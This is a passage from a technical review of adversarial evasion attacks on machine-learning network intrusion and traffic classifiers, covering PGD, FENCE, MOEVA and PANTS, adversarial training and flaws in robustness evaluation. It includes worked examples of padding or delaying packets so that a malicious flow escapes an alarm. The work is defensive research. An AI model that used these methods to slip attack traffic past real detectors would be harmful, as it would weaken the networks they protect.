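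The choice of attack matters even more for tree ensembles. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost detector with 97.4% clean accuracy on UNSW-NB15. Its accuracy, averaged over perturbation budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, was 88.6% under ZOO and 29.9% under Square Attack. Testing with ZOO alone would have made the detector look robust, because ZOO's gradient estimate is near zero on a tree ensemble and the attack moves almost at random.

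### Why old adversarial examples overstate robustness

Retraining can give a detector new weak points that the old adversarial examples do not reveal, as the example detector from earlier shows. FGSM at ε = 0.05 turned its 10-packet flow into a record with −40 packets, which the detector missed. Suppose retraining on many such records changes only the weight on packet count, from +6 to −10, because a very low packet count has become a sign of an attack.

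| Record | Score before retraining | Score after retraining | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 0.642 | 0.482 | alarm |
| Old FGSM example (−40 packets) | −0.458 | 0.182 | alarm |
| New FGSM example (60 packets) | not applicable | −0.818 | no alarm |

The flow still evades the retrained detector at the same ε, because FGSM against the new weights raises the packet count instead of lowering it. Testing only on the old example would miss this and make the detector look robust. The new score is lower than the one the attack reached before retraining, because the weights now add up to 26 instead of 22, so the same ε can change the score more.

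Retraining can also teach a detector to recognise the perturbation instead of the attack, as with the negative packet counts described earlier. The TCP flag causes the same problem. After FGSM, the flag is 0.95 or −0.05 in a malicious flow and 1.05 or 0.05 in a benign one, so it alone identifies the class of every altered record. Altering only malicious flows does not solve this, because any fractional flag would then indicate an attack.

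Nobody has shown that Gurung and colleagues' detector learned such a shortcut, and their ten classes would make the pattern messier. But Alatawi's results show that attacks leave recognisable traces in flow records. A LightGBM classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight attacks had altered a flow, and almost perfect on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. A detector can learn those traces just as easily. An attacker can remove them by rounding the flag back to 1 or using a different tool.

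### What an adapted attack would show

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defenders change the defence, they need a new attack. The paper also recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by the attack that does best against it. For Alatawi's ensemble, that score would be at least 0.27 instead of 0.03, even without a new attack, because ZOO alone succeeds on 27% of its examples.

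Image-classification researchers began to insist on adaptive tests, in which the attack is tailored to the defence, after many defences had failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that most proposed defences are soon shown to be incorrect, in large part because security is hard to evaluate. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the developers had tried to run adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defence.

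For a neural detector, a basic adaptive test is PGD against the final weights, with several random starts and enough steps to cross the whole perturbation budget. Heydari and Nyarko used the final weights but too few steps, and they acknowledge that they didn't test against an attacker who tailors the attack to their defence. They did test an attacker with limited access, who uses 10,000 queries to the detector to label noisy copies of test flows and trains a substitute network on those labels. Their detector kept 85.1% accuracy against adversarial examples from the substitute at a nominal ε of 0.15. Elsewhere they describe halving ε for this test, so the actual ε may have been 0.075.

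An attack on a tree ensemble has to search the trees. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* ran such a search on a random forest and XGBoost, both trained without adversarial examples on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of simulated attacks. For each feature that an attacker could change, the search tried values just below and just above up to 24 of the model's thresholds within the budget. It kept the value that made the flow look least malicious to the model, then moved to the next feature, and it went through all the features three times. Changing one feature at a time could miss an effective combination, so the study also ran an exact solver on the trees.

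Even at ε = 0.2, a budget that roughly doubles a typical feature, both ensembles detected 99.7% of altered attacks under the threshold search, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The exact solver confirmed that they were robust.

Differences in experimental design may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Raj and colleagues, whose random forest fell to 26.8% accuracy at ε = 0.01 on adversarial examples made with a surrogate model. Raj and colleagues let the attack change all 30 features, including the flow identifier, the ports and the timestamp. They also altered benign flows, and counted both false alarms and attacks assigned to the wrong class as errors. The CIC-IDS2017 study removed identifiers, limited the attack to 42 features under the sender's control, altered only attacks, and counted any alarm as a detection. The data and the scaling also differed, so it is unclear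 how much each choice contributed. But some of the weakness that adversarial training repairs in same-attack studies may come from features that a detector should never have used or that an attacker cannot change.

An adaptive test of Gurung and colleagues' retrained XGBoost would run a threshold search or Square Attack against it, with a stated ε, on malicious flows only. An adaptive attack on Alatawi's ensemble would need to change a flow so that the ensemble classified it as neither "attack" nor "adversarial". Either defence might survive, but the result would settle the question only if the researchers reported how extensive the search was.

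### What the same-attack tests establish

These tests provide stronger evidence when a defence fails than when it succeeds, because a stronger attack within the same budget can only lower a robust accuracy score. The 31.5% that Nasir and colleagues report at ε = 0.3 is good evidence that their network is not robust at that budget. The 94.5% for an XGBoost model under one fixed attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

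These tests show that undefended detectors are vulnerable to feature-space perturbations. Neural networks and tree ensembles lost accuracy on IoT and enterprise data under several families of attack. The tests also show that models can learn to recognise a known perturbation with little loss of overall accuracy. Gurung and colleagues' retrained XGBoost lost about 0.1 percentage points on 3.9 million unaltered flows, a test set large enough that chance is unlikely to have affected the figure much. Rajhans and Khawarev added FGSM examples at ε = 0.05 to the training data of a small neural network and raised its average accuracy under attack by 8 to 12 points, with smaller gains on UNSW-NB15 than on phishing addresses.

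This is useful protection against an attacker who generates altered records on a generic surrogate with a public toolkit and can't adapt to the hardened model because they get no feedback from the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues considered an attacker without feedback the most realistic. However, that attacker would train a different surrogate from the defender's and choose other settings. Alatawi used one surrogate for both training and testing, so the test doesn't show how much protection would remain. It would take little extra work to generate the test examples on a second surrogate with a different architecture, at several values of ε.

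Adversarial training can also make detectors worse on unaltered traffic. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) describes retraining detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial IoT traffic, with examples of an attack designed to manipulate the false positive rate. The retrained detectors recognised held-out examples of that attack, but one, a hybrid neural network, lost 51% of its recall on unaltered port scans and 73% on unaltered SQL injections. Another fell to about 52% accuracy when only 5% of its training data was adversarial.

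## Training on PGD, testing with constraint-respecting attacks on botnet traffic

An attacker who has to send real traffic cannot use most of the records that PGD generates, so the same-attack tests do not show whether a detector trained on such records also resists records that satisfy the constraints of real traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained three botnet detectors with PGD and attacked them with FENCE, the constraint-respecting attack by Chernikova and Oprea. All three detectors were completely robust to it.

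### How the botnet experiment worked

Dyrmishi and colleagues used CTU-13, the Czech Technical University's recordings of botnet and ordinary traffic. They chose three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, and trained on some recordings of each and tested on others. Each record totals the connections, packets, bytes and durations for a list of common ports, rather than describing a single flow, so a bot changes its record by sending more traffic on one of those ports. Bots account for only 0.74% of the Neris records and 0.25% of the Rbot records.

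They scaled the features to z-scores and trained three versions of a plain neural network for ten epochs each: one on unaltered data, one with adversarial training on PGD examples, and one with adversarial training on FENCE examples. PGD took at most five steps and stopped as soon as a record evaded the detector, as in friendly adversarial training. The budget was 12, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, so this budget allows a change of 12 standard deviations in one feature or about 0.58 standard deviations in each of the 432.

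FENCE ran for 100 steps against each trained detector, altering only botnet records to get them classified as benign. FENCE can convert the altered records back into raw traffic because its changes amount to added connections. Chernikova and Oprea needed as few as 12 extra connections to change a verdict from malicious to benign (this number is unrelated to the budget of 12).

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the records produced by PGD and FENCE against the rules for CTU-13. All of FENCE's records satisfied the rules, but none of PGD's did. The researchers knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered the traffic itself.

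They measured performance on unaltered data by ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random botnet record a higher score than a random benign one. A score of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Botnet | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, PGD training | AUC, FENCE training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, FENCE training |
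|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54 | 97.30 | 96.61 | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot | 63.52 | 63.52 | 59.64 | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut | 79.96 | 78.75 | 71.91 | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |

PGD training lowered AUC by at most 1.2 points. FENCE training gave the same robustness but lowered AUC by up to 8 points. Early stopping may explain the difference, since it leaves PGD's records just past the decision boundary, while FENCE changes whole groups of features and can overshoot it.

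### What the 100% counts

The Neris result is the most convincing of the three because the undefended detector had a real weakness to repair. It separated bots from benign traffic well, but FENCE evaded it every time.

The Rbot results are much weaker evidence. The detector's AUC was 63.5, not much better than chance, and it withstood 84.85% of FENCE's records without any defence. The threat model starts from correctly classified examples, so robust accuracy here probably covers only bots that the detector caught before the attack. A weak detector is likely to catch only the most conspicuous bots, which are hard to disguise because they lie far from its decision boundary. It can therefore reach 100% robust accuracy while missing most of the botnet.

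The stable AUC does not guarantee that the detectors still catch bots, because AUC does not depend on the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 models, includes an example on CTU-13. Adversarial training lowered the AUC of a detector built on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, only from 99.6 to 97.8, but its recall fell from 96.1% to 0.2%. The detector still ranked most bots above most benign records, yet almost no bot crossed the alarm threshold. Dyrmishi and colleagues publish neither recall nor false positive rates for their botnet detectors, so their figures cannot rule out a similar problem or a rise in false alarms.

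### Why impossible records could protect against possible ones

PGD training stopped FENCE partly because both attacks worked with the same kind of budget. Rules only remove records from the set an attacker can use, so every valid record within a distance of 12 was also within PGD's reach. A detector that resists all changes of that size also resists the valid ones. Five steps of PGD do not search the whole set, so this outcome was not guaranteed, but the search was thorough enough in this test.

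The same reasoning gives no protection beyond the budget, which a botnet operator can exceed by adding more traffic.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the transfer by the direction and size of the changes. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For size they use "aggressiveness", the distance an attack moves a record divided by the distance from the original record to the nearest correctly classified record of the target class. They made the same measurements for two other kinds of classifier, which make it possible to test the explanation:

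| Task | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Robust accuracy, undefended | After training on cheap attack | After training on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | PGD | FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | PGD | FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | PGD | FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
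| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Windows malware | PGD | AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Robust accuracy in each row is accuracy against the realistic attack.

Perturbation size is the weaker part of the explanation. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did, although Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the two attacks as similarly aggressive. That gap looks small only compared with the malware case, where the two values differ by a factor of about 2,000.

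Adversarial training may make the fourfold gap unimportant. If the measurements come from the undefended detector, as they do in the text experiments, they describe only the examples that PGD finds at the start of training. As training pushes the boundary outwards, PGD has to move each record further to evade the detector, up to the full budget of 12. The later perturbations could then be as large as FENCE's.

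Direction does not predict the results well either. On film reviews, DeepWordBug, which takes less compute, misspells important words, while TextFooler, the realistic attack, replaces them with synonyms. Their changes had a cosine similarity of 0.89 and nearly equal sizes, a closer match overall than PGD and FENCE on Neris. Yet training on DeepWordBug gave only about a third of the gain that training on TextFooler gave. Dyrmishi and colleagues think this is because TextFooler's examples were more widely scattered, so DeepWordBug left parts of the vulnerable region uncovered. The comparison with Neris is imperfect, because they measured text examples in the network's last hidden layer and botnet records on the input features.

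### One influential feature

PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the total number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. This overlap probably explains more of the botnet result. PGD also altered every other changeable feature slightly, while FENCE left most features alone and changed only two substantially. The undefended detector apparently classified bots as normal if their port 443 traffic looked normal, so training that reduced its reliance on this feature would weaken both attacks.

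The L2 limit helped PGD find the port 443 feature. Under this limit, PGD usually steps along the gradient, so the most influential feature moves furthest. If FENCE had changed only the port 443 feature, a cosine similarity of 0.88 would mean that this feature made up about 77% of the squared length of PGD's change. FGSM moves all features by the same amount, so an FGSM step across 432 features has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with a change to a single feature.

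The flow in the worked example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Padding its packets to 500 bytes changes the scaled byte count by 0.044 and the scaled mean packet size by 0.293. The cosine similarity between that change and a step along the detector's gradient is 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the FGSM step.

The botnet result is therefore weak evidence about detectors trained with FGSM. An FGSM-trained detector could still resist FENCE, because training lowers the weight of any feature that an attacker can exploit within ε. But the similarity in direction that Dyrmishi and colleagues rely on would mostly disappear, and a per-feature budget large enough to cover FENCE's change to port 443 would allow equally large changes to every other feature.

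### Why the malware detector gained almost nothing

The malware experiment used AIMED, an attack that alters Windows program files and runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. Dyrmishi and colleagues altered 1,500 malware samples with each of four attacks and retrained the forest on each set.

Retraining on PGD examples raised robust accuracy from 76.25% to 76.83%, while retraining on AIMED examples raised it to 95.24%. Quadrupling the number of PGD examples to 6,000 made no noticeable difference.

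MOEVA, a genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, produced malware records that all obeyed the feature rules written by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whereas none of PGD's did. Retraining on MOEVA's examples still lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.75%. Obeying the rules was therefore not enough to make training examples useful, and examples that broke the rules had still been of some use on botnet data.

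The cases differ more clearly in whether the training examples covered the region that the attack reached. The malware examples that took little compute to generate stayed within a tiny budget of 0.1, while AIMED moved samples far beyond it and in a different direction. For example, AIMED often changed features that describe which system functions a program imports, and MOEVA did not.

But the contrast has several other possible causes. The botnet detectors were neural networks that saw fresh examples throughout training. The malware detector was a random forest that Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained once, and its PGD examples came from a surrogate neural network. Changing these factors one at a time would show how much each contributed.

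### Searching without gradients

FENCE and PGD both depend on the gradient, so a detector with a misleading gradient could stop both and still be easy to evade. A search that uses only the detector's output can check for this. Simonetto and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 on a CTU-13 dataset whose size and share of bots match the Neris data.

They used two attacks and a combination of them:

- CAPGD is their gradient attack with penalties and repairs. It halves its step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point.
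- MOEVA, the genetic search, ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each, or 10,000 candidates per record.
- CAA, short for Constrained Adaptive Attack, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on records that CAPGD failed to disguise.

The targets were five neural networks for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other. RLN adjusts the penalty on each weight, which leaves few active connections. STG learns which features to switch off. VIME first learns the structure of the data without labels.

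Simonetto and colleagues attacked only bots, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Their clean accuracy covers only bots, so it equals recall. Bots that the detector missed before the attack count as errors, and invalid adversarial records count as failed attacks.

| Model | Recall, ordinary training | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | Recall, PGD training | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
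| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

CAPGD did not get any more bots past the undefended models. The same attack cut RLN's accuracy on a credit-scoring dataset from 68.3% to 0.2%, so it works where the constraints are simpler. It probably failed on CTU-13 because of the dataset's 360 relations, which had also caused C-PGD to fail in 2021. FENCE, by contrast, builds such relations into its updates. MOEVA evaded TabNet every time, but it took 98 to 157 seconds per model, while CAPGD took less than 10.

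VIME provides the best independent support for the result of Dyrmishi and colleagues. PGD training raised its accuracy under attack from 40.8% to 94.0%. The attack that had broken it does not use gradients, so a misleading gradient alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. By contrast, PGD training destroyed TabNet's recall and left no robustness to measure.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of this work, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) trained with unusually small changes. They used PGD with ε = 4/255, a standard value for images that equals about 1.6% of a feature's range on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's botnet figures for RLN, VIME and TabTransformer match those from 2024. If the limit applied to each feature separately, as it usually does with images, the training examples resembled FGSM's more than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues did. MOEVA could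 use its whole budget of 0.5 on one feature, about 32 times the training limit. The VIME result would then be the closest evidence in this group that robustness to small, evenly spread changes carries over to larger valid ones.

Simonetto and colleagues concluded that training on unconstrained examples is sufficient. That holds for the botnet data at the strength they tested. On the credit-scoring data, the same training raised VIME's robust accuracy only from 6.6% to 14.7%, and on phishing addresses the three trained models had robust accuracy between 56% and 70%.

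### Why the undefended detectors scored so differently

On what appears to be the same botnet data, FENCE evaded Dyrmishi and colleagues' undefended detector every time, while MOEVA could not disguise any additional bots from two of the five undefended models. The choice of model probably accounts for much of the gap. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues' genetic search fooled a plain neural network on all 389 records, which agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' result on a similar network. STG and TabTransformer may rely more on features that the attacker cannot change. If a detector gave no weight to the 432 changeable features, no permitted attack could change its output.

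The budgets are hard to compare because the scales differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues allowed a total change of 12 standard deviations. Simonetto and colleagues allowed 0.5, which appears to apply to features scaled from 0 to 1, as in their earlier work, and would let an attack move one feature across half its range. That is 50 standard deviations for a byte count that spans 100, about four times the budget of Dyrmishi and colleagues, but only 5 for a feature that spans 10, less than half their budget.

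A larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap. When Simonetto and colleagues raised theirs tenfold, to 5, TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell from 95.3% to 86.5% and VIME's from 40.8% to 34.0%. The robust accuracy of the other three models did not change.

A longer search mattered much more. Undefended RLN had 94.0% robust accuracy after 100 generations, but both it and undefended VIME fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. STG and TabTransformer withstood the longer searches. The robust accuracies of PGD-trained VIME (94.0%) and RLN (97.1%) come from the 100-generation search, so they are upper limits.

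At 1,000 generations, MOEVA needs the detector's probability for 100,000 candidates per record, so the longer runs are more useful to a defender checking whether evading records exist than to a real attacker.

Newer attacks may find valid, misclassified records with less effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA produces them more often than earlier attacks while changing fewer features by smaller amounts. This makes CaFA a demanding test for a detector that learned from PGD's many small changes. Writing rules for each new dataset also remains an obstacle. Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud note in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (2025) that there was still no general way to adapt an existing attack to a new constrained domain.

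### Detectors that look robust because they flag too much

Some results in TabularBench show that adversarial training can produce detectors that come close to labeling every record "botnet". Labeling every record this way gives a robust accuracy of 100% on bots, but the detector is useless.

The benchmark uses CAA on the same five model types, with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of extra training data. Some of that data comes from generators, such as the variational autoencoder TVAE, which learn to imitate real records. Cutmix, a simpler method, combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class. These are some of its results on CTU-13:

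| Model | Adversarial training | Extra data | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall | Robust accuracy on bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | yes | TVAE | 43.6% | 1.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| VIME | yes | TVAE | 0.7% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |
| TabNet | yes | none | 99.3% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VIME | no | none | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| VIME | yes | none | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
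| RLN | yes | Cutmix | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

STG with TVAE data has higher robust accuracy than any of the PGD-trained detectors in the 2024 experiment, but it also flags about 57% of benign records. That is roughly 31,000 false alarms in a test set of 55,000 records with about 400 bots. VIME with TVAE data flags almost every record.

Adversarial training is not the only cause. STG trained on TVAE data without adversarial examples had a precision of 6.1%, and adversarial training made it much worse. VIME trained on TVAE data flagged nearly every record even without adversarial training.

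The benchmark's main comparison does not show this problem because it measures clean and robust accuracy only on the critical class, here bots. STG with TVAE data scores 98.3% on both. Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of their main figures and publish precision and recall in an appendix. They describe collapse as a Matthews correlation coefficient of zero. This coefficient combines true and false positives and negatives, and zero means no better than chance. STG with TVAE data has a coefficient of 0.072, so a filter that removed only zeros would keep it.

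TabNet fails in the opposite way, labelling almost every record benign, yet its overall accuracy is 99.3%.

The benchmark also shows that attacks ignoring the data's constraints can understate a model's vulnerability. Such an attack did not reduce the recall of undefended VIME (95.1%) or undefended TabNet (96.1%), because the evaluation counts invalid records as failed attacks. The constraint-respecting attack cut VIME's recall to 40.8% and TabNet's to zero.

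The VIME pair without extra data shows the clearest real gain. Adversarial training more than doubled robust accuracy while leaving precision at 99.7% and recall at 95.1%. Those figures correspond to about one false alarm among some 54,600 benign records.

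## Tests against traffic altered at the packet level

FENCE, the attack in the botnet experiment, still edits flow records, although an attacker could produce the same changes by adding connections. A packet-level attacker has to delay packets, pad them with meaningless bytes, split them or add new ones, and the exporter then computes every feature from the altered traffic. The attacker can rarely remove packets, because the attack usually needs all of them.

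### One change to the packets moves several features

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, consider an attacker at one end of a connection who controls packets in one direction only. The attacker may delay the flow by at most 20% of its original duration, pad at most 20% of the packets and add at most 20 new packets. These limits are meant to keep the traffic useful to its sender. For the invented flow of ten 60-byte packets in 2 seconds, they allow 0.4 seconds of delay, two padded packets and 20 new ones.

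| Change | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 s | 10 | 600 | 60 | 0.64 | yes |
| Longest permitted delay | 2.4 s | 10 | 600 | 60 | 0.63 | yes |
| 20 extra packets of 60 bytes | 2 s | 30 | 1,800 | 60 | 0.73 | yes |
| Two packets padded to 435 bytes | 2 s | 10 | 1,350 | 135 | 0.22 | yes |
| Two packets padded to 1,185 bytes | 2 s | 10 | 2,850 | 285 | −0.63 | no |

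Adding small packets makes the flow more suspicious, because the extra bytes don't offset the higher packet count. With a fuller feature set, padding would also raise the maximum packet length and the spread of packet sizes, and the attacker could not control these effects separately.

Packet-level limits also allow different changes than a perturbation budget does. At ε = 0.05, FGSM could lengthen any flow by 5 seconds, while the 20% rule allows 0.4 seconds for this flow and 20 seconds for one that lasts 100. In the last row of the table, mean packet size changes by three times that ε and the packet count stays the same.

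### How PANTS turns a gradient into packets

PANTS is a tool for defenders, who have full access to their own classifier. It combines a gradient attack with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that finds a solution to a set of equations and inequalities or determines that none exists.

1. **Target:** PANTS computes the flow's features and runs PGD to find feature values that would fool the classifier. For random forests, it uses ZOO. The search does not have to stay within a small ε.
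2. **Ranking:** it orders the target values by how much each matters to the misclassification.
3. **Solving:** it asks the solver for packets that meet the most important target and obey the rules. It then adds the next target, keeps it if a solution still exists and drops it if not.
4. **Check:** it computes the features of the resulting packets and runs the classifier on them. The attack succeeds only if the classifier now gives a wrong answer.

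Jin and Apostolaki illustrate the equations with a flow of three packets, in which the attacker sends packets 1 and 3 and the other side replies with packet 2. Write t for the original gap before each packet and l for its length. The unknowns are the added delays d₁ and d₃ and the added padding b₁ and b₃. Three kinds of rule apply:

- **Targets from PGD:** the mean gap, (t₁ + d₁ + t₂ + t₃ + d₃) / 3, must equal the value PGD chose, and so must the mean length, (l₁ + b₁ + l₂ + l₃ + b₃) / 3.
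- **Network and attacker:** delays and padding cannot be negative, and no padded packet may exceed 1,500 bytes.
- **Usefulness:** d₁ + d₃ ≤ 0.2 × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃).

To avoid contradictions such as a minimum gap larger than the maximum gap, PANTS may drop targets but never the other rules.

In the worked example, FGSM produced a record with a mean size of 135 bytes, −40 packets, a duration of 7 seconds, 5,600 bytes and a flag of 0.95. A solver can meet the mean-size target by padding two packets to 435 bytes each. It has to reject the packet count, the flag, the duration (the limit is 2.4 seconds) and the byte count, since 5,600 bytes at 135 bytes per packet would take 41.5 packets. The resulting flow scores 0.22 and still raises an alarm. Tripling the step to ε = 0.15 raises the mean-size target to 285 bytes, which the solver can meet by padding two packets to 1,185 bytes each, and the flow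 then evades detection.

### The classifiers PANTS attacked

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three kinds of traffic classifier, none of them an intrusion detector. For each, they trained a plain neural network, a random forest, a transformer and a convolutional network.

| Classifier | Data | Accuracy before hardening | Accuracy after hardening with PANTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detection | 8,577 flows, 29% of them through a VPN | 89.0–94.0% | 86.0–93.8% |
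| Application identification | 7,134 flows from 18 mobile apps | 76.7–82.1% | 74.0–81.4% |
| Video-call quality | 37,274 one-second samples, 11 resolutions | 78.2–82.2% | 79.0–81.7% |

The plain network and the random forest take statistics such as packet counts, mean sizes and gaps as input, so they are the closest to a flow-based detector. The transformer and the convolutional network use the size, direction and timing of up to 400 packets directly.

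On application identification, the attacker at one end of the connection fooled the plain network 81.12% of the time, the convolutional network 94.25% and the transformer 99.80%. Jin and Apostolaki also modelled a compromised on-path router that can only delay packets, again by at most 20%. The median success rate over all classifiers, models and both attackers was 35.31%.

Two earlier tools succeeded less often under the same limits. Amoeba, which learns by trial and error how to alter packets without access to the model's internals, had a median success rate of 19.57%. BAP, which trains a generator to perturb each packet, reached 10.31%, partly because it cannot enforce limits that apply to a whole flow. Amoeba's success rate also varied between runs, from 76.15% to 93.45% against the transformer for application identification, while PANTS stayed between 99.75% and 100%. A defender who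 tested a hardened model with only one run of Amoeba could therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

### Four ways of hardening, and a contradiction

Jin and Apostolaki compared four ways of hardening the application classifier. One is PGD adversarial training on altered flows alone. The other three use iterative augmentation, their term for adversarial retraining in several rounds. In each round, they attack the current model, add the resulting examples to the original data, and train further. The three differ only in whether the examples come from PGD, Amoeba or PANTS. An earlier version of the work reports that three rounds were usually enough and that the transformer sometimes needed five.

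| Hardening | Can the examples occur as traffic? | Accuracy | Robustness to PANTS | Robustness to Amoeba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | not necessarily | falls | improves | improves |
| Augmentation with PGD examples | not necessarily | holds | no gain | no gain |
| Augmentation with Amoeba examples | yes | holds | little gain | improves |
| Augmentation with PANTS examples | yes | holds | improves | improves |

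The random forest could not take part in PGD training, so it appears only in the augmentation tests, with ZOO in place of PGD.

The article gives two conflicting accounts of the effect of PGD. According to its introduction, which cites the experiments as evidence, adversarial training on unrealisable examples lowers accuracy without much improving robustness. According to the experimental section, PGD adversarial training made models more robust against both PANTS and Amoeba, but less accurate. The plot of accuracy against attack success supports the second account, as does a plot in the introduction in which ordinary adversarial training reduces both vulnerability and accuracy. The introduction seems to have merged two findings, that PGD adversarial training lowers accuracy and that PGD augmentation does not improve robustness.

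As in the botnet result, where PGD training stopped FENCE completely, training on records that may be impossible made the application-traffic detectors more robust to attacks that a sender could carry out. The botnet detectors lost less performance from the training, at most 1.2 points of AUC.

Part of the robustness gained by PGD training could also come from models that produce almost the same output for every flow, as some detectors in TabularBench did.

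The most likely reason for the gap between the two uses of PGD is that augmentation attacks the model only a few times, while PGD training attacks it at every update. PANTS also uses only a few rounds, but its examples correspond to traffic an attacker could send. Jin and Apostolaki argue that the set of realisable examples is smaller than the set of adversarial ones, and so easier to cover. A model trained on realisable examples need not give up accuracy to defend against records that no sender could produce.

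### What the 52.7% measures

Jin and Apostolaki define the improvement in robustness as the relative fall in attack success. If attackers fooled a classifier 80% of the time before hardening and 40% after, its robustness improved by 50%. To measure this, they generated new attacks on the hardened models with PANTS and BAP, and trained a new Amoeba attacker against each one. Many same-attack tests on intrusion detectors do not generate new attacks against the hardened model.

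| Examples used in hardening | Attacked by PANTS | Attacked by Amoeba | Attacked by BAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 49.98% | 50.52% | 52.7% |
| Amoeba | 20.89% | 36.89% | 7.50% | 21.8% |

Hardening with PANTS roughly halved the success of all three attacks, including two not used in training. Hardening with Amoeba helped mostly against Amoeba, although its examples also obeyed the limits on the attacker, so realisable examples were not enough without variety. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba repeatedly exploits the same weakness. PANTS produced between 1.16 and 180 examples per original flow, depending on the model, the task and the attacker. Jin and Apostolaki also kept altered flows that failed to fool the model, because these lie closer to the decision boundary than the originals.

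A control experiment tested whether extra data alone could explain the gain in robustness. The same models were hardened with equal amounts of traffic from NetShare, a generator that imitates real packet traces but is not designed to evade detectors. This hardly changed their robustness.

The claim that accuracy doesn't suffer is slightly overstated. The lower end of the accuracy range fell by 3.1 points for VPN detection and 2.7 for application identification, although the upper ends barely changed. A loss of that size may be tolerable when classifying traffic by application, but it could multiply an intrusion detector's false alarms.

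### Attackers outside the training limits

Jin and Apostolaki also tested the hardened plain network and convolutional network for application identification against attackers with other limits, with and without access to the model. Some attackers could delay the flow by up to 40%, pad 40% of the packets, add 40 new ones and split 40% of the packets in two. No attacker split packets during training. Against an attacker with twice the limits and the ability to split packets, the hardened plain network was 72% more robust than the original.

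Jin and Apostolaki attribute this robustness beyond the training limits to the features the model learns. They think training steers it away from coincidental patterns in the dataset and towards patterns that survive tampering. This fits their results, but they did not test it directly. They also say that attacks still succeed against the hardened models, that stronger attacks can't be ruled out, and that in at least one case the hardened model was not robust enough.

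Examples that PANTS generates against one model often fool models it had no access to. On application identification, examples made against one of the four model types fooled another more than half the time in most pairings, and those made against the convolutional network fooled the random forest 70.44% of the time. An operator who buys a closed detector could therefore use a surrogate model to look for its weak points.

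The main practical drawback is the solver's speed. PANTS generates about 1.7 examples per second, eight times as many as Amoeba. At that rate, generating one example for each of the 9.1 million training flows in Gurung and colleagues' IoT experiment would take about 62 days, so an operator would have to sample the data or use many machines. Someone would also have to write the rules for each feature set.

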